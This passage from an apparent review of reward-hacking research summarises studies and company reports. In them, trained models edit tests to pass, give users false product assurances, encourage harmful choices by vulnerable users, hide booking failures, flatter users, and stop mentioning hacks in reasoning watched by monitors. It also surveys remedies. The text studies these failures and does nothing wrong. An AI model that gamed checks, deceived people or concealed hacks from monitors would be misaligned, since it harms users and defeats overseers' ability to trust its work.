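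In both studies, the researchers tested models on fixed pairs of responses. The results show where a student misjudges responses, but not whether a policy would produce more of those responses.

### Separating frequency from severity

Average quality can fall for different reasons. Suppose good responses have a quality of 1, and 20% of responses are bad, with a quality of 0.5. The average is 0.9. It falls to 0.8 if the share of bad responses doubles to 40%, but also if their share stays at 20% and their quality drops to 0. The curves from gold reward models don't show which change occurred.

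In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task in which bad responses are easy to count. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target and write the result into a program. It can also edit the program's test or change the problem, so a response can pass the test without solving the original task. The automatic test is the evaluator here, so these are approved-but-bad responses.

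When the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly, two of eight models learned to cheat and the others improved at the real task. They then took models that had not cheated and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, 1.2% of which contained cheating. The models still almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning. By the end, one 7-billion-parameter model cheated on 96.3% of problems when it always chose its most likely output. A Llama model of similar size stayed near zero.

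Some of the trained models switched from correct solutions to cheating, although both earned the same reward. Training seems to have favoured a trick that works on many problems, as in Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment.

Khalifa and colleagues also recorded how the models cheated. The 7-billion-parameter model removed the test's check in nearly every case, much like the cheating in its training examples. A 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone always changed the target number. The breakdown covers only the trained models, so it does not show how the mix of cheating methods changed during training.

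In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) could measure how bad each response was. Their 4-billion-parameter policy explained why an automatic rule had allowed or blocked a request. Each request had ten features, and a program calculated exactly which of them had determined the decision. The true score rewarded an explanation for citing those features and no others.

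One faulty verifier checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision, so it did not penalize extra features. The policy learned to pad its explanations, in one example citing eight features when only three mattered. The proxy score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true score instead raised it to 0.871. The fault grew within each explanation, so a simple count of good and bad responses could have missed it.

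The more accurate of two faulty verifiers did more harm. Before training, the verifier that ignored padding preferred the worse of two explanations 20.8% of the time, while the one that checked only the final decision did so 50.4% of the time, no better than chance. But the policy soon got every decision right, so the second verifier gave it nothing to learn from in 137 of 150 steps, and the true score ended at 0.714. The first verifier kept pushing the policy in a harmful direction. In all ten replication runs, it lowered the true score relative to training on the true score, by varying amounts. Arunkumar and colleagues also found that some other imperfect verifiers, including a language model acting as judge, did no harm.

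### When the trusted score is also wrong

True quality can be calculated exactly only for narrow tasks. For other tasks, the trusted score usually comes from another model, which may miss the same errors as the proxy. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had human experts recheck mathematical solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted. The researchers grouped the problems by how many attempts the policy had needed to produce both an accepted and a rejected solution.

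| Attempts needed | Wrongly accepted, according to human experts | According to DS-R1-Qwen-32B | According to Qwen2.5-72B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28.0% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35.0% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49.0% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

If Rao and colleagues had treated either language model as the gold standard, they would have greatly underestimated the rate of wrong acceptances. The problems in the bottom row are harder than those in the top row, so the increase between them does not show the effect of more attempts on the same problem. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) shows theoretically that, for prompts where good responses are rare enough, the chance that best-of-N accepts a bad response rises with N.

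A trusted model can still reveal exploitation when its weaknesses differ from the proxy's. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) used GPT-4o to check the rewards of a policy trained on mathematics. One model-based verifier had performed well on fixed data, but after about 450 training iterations its rewards diverged sharply from GPT-4o's. A gap like this is good evidence that a policy is exploiting its verifier. If the two scores agree, both may be right or both may share the same mistake.

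These simulations also can't show how common approved-but-bad responses are in real use, because researchers often choose the proportion of bad examples or plant the flaw themselves. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, describes experiments with planted flaws. When a verifier accepted any response containing the word "python", the policy's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When it accepted any response that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a flaw that worked only half the time. How far a flaw spreads therefore depends on how easily the policy can find it and how reliably it earns reward, and both may be different in a deployed system.

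## Experiments with human and simulated users as evaluators

Reward models learn many of their mistakes from people, so the most useful experiments measure both human approval and correctness, before and after training. Wen and colleagues did this for two tasks. In QuALITY, a reading task, each question comes with a story of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and two possible answers, one right and one plausible but wrong. The model had to choose an answer and argue for it. In APPS, a programming task, it had to write a Python program that passed all of a problem's tests.

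The 35 evaluators for the reading task were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had the full story and three minutes to judge each answer. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF, never judged the same question twice, and earned more for correct judgements.

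For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained policies against two reward models. The task-specific model learned from 8,525 human judgements of answers accompanied by arguments, and the general one from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two chatbot responses.

| Setting | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Approval of wrong answers |
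|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. In the first, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

The last column covers only questions that both models got wrong, about 100 in each setting, so it shows that errors became more convincing, not more common. If half of the reading answers are wrong both before and after training, and the rates for the general reward model apply to all of these wrong answers, the share of responses that are bad but approved rises from 23% to 35%.

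Carelessness does not explain the results. Evaluators used the full three minutes on both models' answers to reading questions, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on those from the original. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after RLHF. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models directly on correctness, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often, so the harm came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

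RLHF also changed the kinds of errors the model made. Before RLHF, arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were more consistent, and their invented statistics and selective quotations were more believable. Incorrect programs from the original model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while those from the trained model could pass every test the evaluator wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program passed 58.3%, but the evaluator could easily find its mistake. The trained model's incorrect programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators relied more on their own simple tests.

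### The missing stories

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll set out to build on this work and found problems in its code, which they describe in the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). During reinforcement learning, the code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens before passing it to the policy. GPT-4o classified about 86–88% of the questions as unanswerable from the remaining text. The reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument, but none of the story.

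The policy therefore had to guess most answers. The reward model had no text to check them against, but it could still reward an argument for sounding convincing. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code with the general reward model, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. Their trained policies chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the policy give its argument before its answer. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. A training curve in their appendix starts at 36% and ends at 70%.

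In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and the other changes but removed the full stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement depended on access to the story. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text cannot fully explain the decline in the original setup, as one passage of the article suggests. The new model or the new answer format must have played a part, but the researchers did not test these separately. As in the original finding, the reward still increased with little gain in correctness.

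The re-analysis covered only one of the three settings and had no human evaluators, so it did not test whether the corrected policy's remaining errors would mislead people. Even if approval of wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original experiment, the share of answers that were both wrong and approved would still fall from 24% to 20%, because wrong answers fell from 51% to 28% of the total.

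Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the task-specific setting, but that reward model had not seen the stories either. The programming experiment has a milder version of this flaw, since only about a third of the problem descriptions exceeded the policy's input limit. A limit of 384 tokens on the policy's programs may also have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. But the reward came from running real tests, so it depended partly on correctness. The programming result is therefore the stronger evidence that RLHF can make errors harder for people to catch.

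The original researchers replied that they had left the story out on purpose, because people with little time cannot check every answer against a long text and judges in earlier research had not seen the whole text either. They added that many developers have to shorten inputs because long ones are expensive to train on. Chandna and colleagues answered that judges in the earlier research had other information to help them and that the published paper mentioned neither restriction, but they did not dispute that training on human feedback can reward misleading people.

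The dispute limits what the reading experiments show. Approval-seeking replaces quality most readily when the policy cannot produce a good answer or the evaluator cannot recognize one. The corrected setup had neither problem, and optimizing the reward made the policy more accurate.

### True answers that evaluators cannot check

A policy that has access to the truth can still learn to misstate it if the evaluator can't check. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained shopping assistants that had access to the features of three products, which the customer could not see. Another language model played the customer and rated the assistant immediately after the conversation. The researchers scored the customer's true benefit as −1 for buying a product without the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable option divided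 by the price paid.

During training, satisfaction rose while the true benefit fell below zero. The researchers then trained other assistants with ratings given after the simulated customer had learned whether the product met the requirement, and both measures rose.

An experiment with 200 people compared the two kinds of assistant. Participants chatted with an assistant, decided whether to buy, and rated the service before and after learning the outcome.

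| Average result | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost equal, so a developer who collected only those would have missed the difference. The experiment shows that the timing of the ratings used in training affected how well the assistants served people. It did not include the untrained model, so it does not show how much either assistant had changed from its starting point.

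*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training on immediate ratings, varying only what the assistant knew about the cheapest product. When the assistant knew that the product lacked the feature the customer wanted, it claimed that the product had it 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterwards. When it had no information about the feature, false assurances rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. In terms of the odds formula, training multiplied the odds of a false assurance by about 16 in the first case and 21 in the second. These are averages over many prompts, so they give only a rough idea of the reward advantage on any one of them.

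The assistant also became more likely to confirm a feature that the product had, from 87.5% to 97.8%. This improvement could hide the harm in an overall average. Suppose 90% of products have the requested feature and the assistant knows which ones do. Its overall accuracy would rise from 84.9% to 90.6%, even though its accuracy on the other 10% would fall from 61.9% to 25.8%.

Liang and colleagues estimated the models' beliefs from the probabilities they assigned to answers to multiple-choice questions. They concluded that the models had mostly kept track of the truth but had become less likely to report it. The policy could therefore have given a truthful answer, but the ratings did little to reward one.

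### Selecting for persuasion

Experiments with larger human samples have found smaller losses of accuracy. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, measured how much conversations with language models changed the political opinions of 76,977 British adults. The target was opinion change rather than approval, but both targets can reward a response for its effect on a person regardless of its truth.

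The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would shift someone's view. At each turn of a new conversation, the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With two open models, selecting replies this way increased the average opinion change by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the proportion of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Choosing from 12 replies can make a rare kind of reply up to 12 times as common, so inaccurate replies probably had only a small advantage with this reward model.

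The loss of accuracy seems to have been a side effect. The selected replies contained more factual claims, and conversations with more claims tended to be more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. Unlike selection, fine-tuning on successful conversations increased the proportion of accurate claims, by 4.89 points, but it did not make the model significantly more persuasive.

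In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models of about 8 billion parameters to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people with different personalities voted for one. They fine-tuned the model on the winning messages. In a variant, the model also learned to predict the voters' comments.

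GPT-4o then checked the messages for problems such as false product claims and disinformation. These became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons between a trained model and its original version. Some of the relative increases were large because the problems were rare at first. For example, disinformation in one model's social media posts rose by 188.6%, from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts. In the other model's posts, it fell from 7.78% to 5.53% after the same training.

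Human participants also favored the trained model, saying in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%) that its sales pitch would make them more likely to buy the product. The share of its pitches with false claims had risen only from 2.28% to 2.60%. Even if all of those pitches won, they would account for only about 1.3 of the 6.2 points by which the model beat an even split, assuming GPT-4o caught every false claim. Most of the gain in approval must then have come from something else, such as better writing or subtler exaggeration.

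### A vulnerable minority of users

A policy usually has no information about the paid evaluators who judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on evaluators in general. Users reveal much more about themselves. In a study co-led by Carroll, Williams and colleagues examined what happens when a policy can adapt to the person giving the feedback.

The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and trained it on simulated conversations. In most scenarios, another copy of the same model played the user and rated the responses from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, updated the policy, and repeated the process with new conversations. When all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, the policy learned it within a few rounds. In one ticket-booking scenario, the booking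 system returned an error that the user could not see, and the policy learned to report that the booking had succeeded.

Not every user in a therapy-style conversation would realistically reward harmful encouragement, so Williams and colleagues divided the users into two groups. Vulnerable users rewarded the chatbot for endorsing a harmful wish, such as returning to drug use, and the others rewarded sound advice. A short profile described vulnerable users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. Even when vulnerable users were 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful wishes from them but not from the others. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the vulnerable group became smaller.

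Training changes how the policy treats this minority, but not the minority's size. The ideal policy in the odds formula chooses separately for each prompt, so it would treat a vulnerable user the same whether such users were common or rare. Real training needs enough examples to learn from, and keeping only the extreme ratings may help provide them. If the positive examples are the top-rated sixteenth of all conversations, and those with vulnerable users score highest, 2% of conversations can supply up to 32% of the positive examples.

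The policy can learn to target vulnerable users without an obvious cue such as gullibility. In a variant with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users, the only difference in their profiles was that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The policy learned to target the users who liked red faster than it had learned to target gullible users. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first.

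In another variant, both groups began with identical messages, so the policy could tell them apart only from how the conversation developed. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with other users. When the policy lacks good cues, the rarity of vulnerable users gives them some protection. Suppose harmful encouragement gains 1 point with a vulnerable user and loses 1 point with anyone else. If 2% of users are vulnerable and the policy can't tell which, encouraging everyone loses an average of 0.96 points per user. If it can tell, it can encourage only the vulnerable users and gain the point with each of them without losing any with the rest.

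### Why average tests miss the harm

If 2% of users are vulnerable, about 13% of random samples of 100 conversations will include none of them. Standard tests are even less likely to detect the behaviour, because their prompts usually lack the cues that trigger it.

Williams and colleagues ran their policies on two public benchmarks for sycophancy and one for toxic language. Training often made little difference to the scores, even when all the simulated users had rewarded bad behaviour. When only 2% of users in the therapy conversations were vulnerable, the scores were no different from the original model's. Reporting results by group would reveal the problem if the developer knew which groups to compare, but the experiment with favourite colours shows how hard it could be to guess them.

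Examining a model's internal activity may not solve this problem either. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that had worked very well on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a trigger was present. The detector did little better than chance at recognizing the errors that their own RLHF training had made more convincing.

Williams and colleagues also asked a trained policy to write out its reasoning before replying. Changing the character traits in a user's profile changed the reasoning. The reasoning usually justified harmful advice as being in the user's interest, so a monitor that looked only for openly malicious plans would have missed most cases. Written reasoning may not reveal how a model reached its answer, so these examples are weak evidence about why the policy behaved as it did.

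### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing conventional safety examples into each round of training. The examples did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. They did improve the benchmark scores, which made the policy look safer than it was.

The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini as an outside judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In one version the judge had a general instruction to look for harm, and in another it had a list of principles. In a stricter version, the judge rated harm from 1 to 5, and they removed anything above 2. They also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was consistently best.

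The filter failed in different ways across scenarios. In the therapy and political conversations, the judge removed most of the openly harmful responses, and those that remained were mostly mild. The policy still learned to produce clearly harmful responses, apparently by generalizing from borderline cases. A judge that catches every extreme example may therefore leave enough mild ones to push the policy toward harmful behavior.

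In the booking scenario, the judge had access to the errors hidden from the user, and its instructions described concealing them as deception. Filtering stopped the policy from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The policy instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather, and the judge often let these responses through. The bad responses changed from lies that a user would eventually discover to discouragement that is harder to recognize as a fault.

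These experiments show that such behaviour can emerge, but not how common it would be with real users. A language model supplied the feedback, and some scenarios were artificial. In one, the booking system always failed, and in another, users who took a harmful action always had a good experience. The researchers also found large increases in harmful behaviour with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, so the effect was not limited to one small model.

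## Reports from AI companies' own training runs

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. Part of the training reward came from ratings by ChatGPT's users, who numbered about 500 million a week. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, another language model simulated the users.

In its brief first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025.

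### The reward behind the GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

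A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but user ratings can also favour agreeable answers. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this bias is stronger because the people rating the answers also wrote the prompts. In a comment that appears in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, called any use of thumbs-up data risky because people don't yet understand all the ways it can go wrong.

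An invented example shows how two harmless-looking changes can add up. Suppose a sycophantic answer scores 1 point below an honest one on the primary signal and 2 points above it on user feedback. If feedback has weight v and the primary signal has weight 1 − v, the sycophantic answer's total advantage is 2v − (1 − v) = 3v − 1. Suppose also that the base policy is sycophantic 5% of the time and that β = 5.

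| | Weight of user feedback | Sycophantic answer's advantage | Share of sycophantic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.7% |
| With either change alone | 0.3 | −0.1 | 3.1% |
| With both changes | 0.4 | +0.2 | 12.5% |

Compared with the base policy, sycophancy is rarer with either change alone but two and a half times as common with both.

OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. Neither account reports a training run without the thumbs-up signal, so they don't establish how much the signal contributed, though it is a plausible cause. The company also saw cases where memory made the effects of sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it generally does.

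### Why the tests missed it

Before a launch, OpenAI runs the new model on fixed sets of test prompts that cover mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. The results for the April update were generally good. The company then ran A/B tests, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

The A/B tests were a poor check on this problem because they measured approval and engagement, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The update had trained the model partly on those same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users would probably have rated the new model well whether its answers had become better or only more agreeable.

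No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but had not yet made that research part of the process. The safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI used tests for false statements and deception mainly to track progress from one model to the next.

OpenAI's expert testers talk to each new model and judge it against the company's published description of how its models should behave. Some said that this model felt slightly off, and some were more concerned about its changed tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good test results and satisfied users, and launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

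The testers were right this time, but one episode is weak evidence of how reliable such impressions are. OpenAI does not report how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well.

### The withdrawal and the changes that followed

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

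Going back to the old model removed every part of the update at once, so it could not show which part had caused the problem. The episode shows that sycophancy can become noticeable in a commercial product, but OpenAI gave no figures for how often the model was sycophantic before or after the update, so the size of the increase is unknown.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would give long-term user satisfaction more weight when it used feedback. That fits the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, in which assistants served customers better when trained on ratings given after the customers had learned whether the product met their needs. But someone who never discovers that the advice was bad may stay satisfied for a long time.

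OpenAI also changed its launch process. It began adding sycophancy tests and said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a launch even if A/B tests looked good. It planned an optional early trial for some updates and promised to give more weight to its testers' impressions.

### Training pressure on the written reasoning

Google has published figures on a different kind of approval, from a training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. Google measured how often the model mentioned its reward hacks, which are ways to earn the reward without doing the task properly. If such pressure makes mentioned hacks score worse, a model can score better by using a hack without mentioning it.

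The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the course of training:

- words related to hacking became 61% less frequent
- features of solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common
- the proportion of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The last figure is a share of hacks, not of all responses, so it could have risen simply because the model stopped using the hacks it had previously mentioned. The 26% increase makes that unlikely. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start.

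| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

By this estimate, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common. A monitor that counted only mentioned hacks would have shown a 10% drop, while total hacking rose by 26%.

The 61% figure is based on word counts, so mentioned hacks may have fallen by a different amount. If they did fall by 61%, the total number of hacks would have fallen by about 45%, but the number of unmentioned hacks would still have risen by about 77%.

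If the pressure on the reasoning favoured hacks that the written reasoning did not mention over those it did, the unmentioned hacks are the approved-but-bad responses here. Training multiplied the odds that a hack went unmentioned by about 4.5. Much of the change was a shift from mentioned hacks to unmentioned ones.

In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the earlier drop in mentions. It does not show that this pressure caused the 26% rise in signs of hacking, because ordinary training against an imperfect check can also cause such a rise.

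Google analyzed this small, existing run after the fact, and it was not part of any production model. The percentages may differ for a large run. According to a passage from the report that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's policy is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal.

### A harmless habit in production models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how models that the public used developed an unwanted habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more frequent. The text does not give the original rates, so both words could still have been rare after these increases.

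The habit of mentioning goblins is a mild example of an approved-but-bad response, since a single mention can be charming and the problem is mostly the repetition. It is useful evidence because the word is easy to count and OpenAI identified a reward that favoured it.

ChatGPT lets users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", had instructions to be playful. A reward meant to encourage this style also favoured creature metaphors. OpenAI compared outputs for the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", and in 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward tended to score the outputs with those words higher. Those outputs may have scored higher partly because they were more playful in other ways. If so, the words had a spurious correlation with the intended style, since they often accompanied it but weren't necessary to it.

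By the time of GPT-5.4, the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. It averaged about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. An average over all responses would have hidden most of this difference.

The habit also spread to responses where the reward did not apply. During training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. The odds formula predicts no increase on prompts without the reward, but a real network shares its parameters across prompts, so training on some prompts can change its responses to others, as in the multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues. The rise in goblin mentions suggests that the same kind of spread can happen in a commercial model.

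A habit can also pass from one model to the next through training data. OpenAI reuses some model-written answers as fine-tuning examples, and it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5. That model never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. In the odds formula, the reused answers could have raised the base share, making the habit more common before any reward acted on it. GPT-5.5 also differed from GPT-5.4 in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the examples.

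OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured the words, and filtered them out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, telling the model to avoid mentioning the creatures.

### What companies can see and choose to publish

These reports are not a representative sample of training runs, and they probably underrepresent the failures that are hardest to detect. Users noticed the flattery and the goblins, which gave OpenAI a reason to investigate and explain them. People are less likely to complain about a bad response if they approve of it because they can't see what is wrong with it.

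Companies also choose which earlier models to compare a new one with. thezvi objects that Google's report switches between earlier models so that Gemini 4 Argon always comes out ahead, and gives sycophancy as the clearest case. A favourable comparison of finished models also can't show what a particular reward did during training.

Independent tests avoid some of this selection. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from the security company Gray Swan, which measured reward hacking in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was at 4.1%, and several other companies' models were above 10%. Modern training therefore doesn't always produce high rates. The results don't include each model's rate before reinforcement learning, so they can't show whether training increased or reduced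 hacking.

Low rates can still matter for an agent that has many chances to cheat. If each chance carried an independent 0.8% risk, an agent with 100 chances would cheat at least once about 55% of the time.

OpenAI has since developed a way to estimate such rates before release. It takes the beginnings of real conversations, has the new model continue them, and uses automatic graders to count known kinds of bad behaviour. This comes close to measuring s(π), the share of bad responses over a realistic set of prompts. To test the method, OpenAI recorded in advance its predictions for 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour in GPT-5.4 Thinking.

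The method is most useful when a behaviour's frequency changes, because otherwise the previous model's rate is a good guide. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, for behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate than the previous model's rate in 8 of 11 cases and more accurate than tests with deliberately challenging prompts in 4 of 4. The samples are small, and a fair coin would land heads at least 8 times in 11 tosses about 11% of the time. The simulation can also miss behaviours that are very rare in the sampled conversations, and its graders check only for faults that OpenAI already knows about.

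## Tests of remedies: reweighting, relabelling and corrected rewards

Researchers usually test remedies for minority-group failures on fixed datasets. A remedy for bad responses that win approval faces a harder test, because developers then optimize a policy against the corrected reward, and optimization tends to exploit any remaining errors.

### Retraining on confident examples

Liu and colleagues designed a remedy, Enhanced-W2S, for weak-to-strong training in which the minority's share differs between the teacher's data and the student's. After the student has learned from the teacher's labels, the developer retrains it on only the examples about which it is most confident. The developer does not need to know which group any example belongs to.

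The retraining uses a loss that tolerates wrong labels. If the student gives the teacher's label a probability of p, the loss is

(1 − p^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1.

As q approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary loss, −ln p. At p = 0.01, the ordinary loss is 4.6, while q = 0.5 gives a loss of 1.8 and a gradient one tenth as large. A student that gives its teacher's label a very low probability therefore changes its answer much less.

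Liu and colleagues tested the method on their four image datasets, using either a biased teacher with balanced unlabelled data or a balanced teacher with biased unlabelled data. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 cases, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose by 21% in relative terms. The three cases without improvement in average accuracy all used a biased teacher.

With a biased teacher, the method works partly by dropping minority examples, which the student is less confident about. On Waterbirds, keeping every example instead of only those the student was confident about lowered worst-group accuracy by 8.6 points in this setting, while returning to the ordinary loss lowered it by only 2.4. Dropping minority examples helps the minority group, probably because the teacher labelled many of them wrongly.

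That solution is less suitable for a reward model. As the policy produces more responses of a rare kind, the reward model has to judge more of them, but the filter would remove those responses from its training data. Confidence is also a poor guide when evaluators consistently make the same mistake. A reward model that has learned to prefer flattery may be very confident about flattering answers, so the filter would keep them. The experiments measured accuracy on fixed images and did not optimize a policy against the retrained student.

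### Reward models trained to ignore shortcuts

Another approach is to keep the reward model from relying on misleading features in the first place. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) present one such method, PRISM, in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*. They measured length and variety of vocabulary by rule and had GPT-4o rate other features, such as sycophancy. PRISM penalizes correlations between these features and the reward. It also requires a larger difference in score between two responses when their features are similar.

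On RM-Bench, a test set in which style can mislead a reward model, PRISM's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. Its average accuracy was 71.0%, compared with 70.1% for the next best model. But removing the correlations did not make it reliable on the hardest comparisons, where style favours the worse answer. It was right on only 46.9% of these, slightly worse than guessing.

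The rated features also included helpfulness, which a reward model is supposed to reward. Penalizing the correlation between helpfulness and the reward could therefore remove part of the intended signal.

Ye and colleagues tested PRISM on policies, using best-of-8 and DPO. The resulting responses won more comparisons than those obtained with three other reward models and were of moderate length. But best-of-8 is weak optimization, since it can make a group of responses at most eight times as common. The tests measured only win rates and length, so they don't show whether sycophantic responses became rarer.

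*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reduces the weight of training comparisons where the reward model's preference may depend only on style. It uses rules to neutralize the preferred response's formatting, wordiness or tone, then measures how much the reward model's preference changes. A large change reduces the comparison's weight, to as little as a tenth. With a 4-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy on RM-Bench's hardest comparisons rose from 41.3% to 50.0%.

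When the researchers calculated the weights once, before training, overall accuracy was 66.4%, compared with 69.0% for ordinary training. Recalculating them throughout training raised it to 73.1%. The comparisons were the same in each case, so the fixed weights became outdated only because the reward model changed. A changing policy could also make them outdated, but the researchers tested DynaCF only on benchmarks and did not optimize a policy against it.

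### Reweighting old comparisons as the policy moves

A reward model cannot fit every response equally well, so the best compromise depends on which responses it has to judge. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adjust that compromise as the policy changes. They keep the original comparisons and labels but give each comparison the weight

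[π(y₁)/π_base(y₁)] · [π(y₂)/π_base(y₂)],

where y₁ and y₂ are the two responses and π is the current policy. Comparisons between responses that have become more likely count for more. With unlimited data, the retrained reward model is the best available fit to evaluators' preferences over the current policy's responses.

Rare groups are a problem for reweighting when data are limited. Suppose a group's share of responses to every prompt rises from 1% to 50%. Among 100,000 comparisons of the base policy's responses, only about ten would be between two responses from the group. Under the new policy, such pairs make up a quarter of the total, so each of the ten would need a weight of 2,500. A few unusual judgements could then strongly affect the reward model. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest weight.

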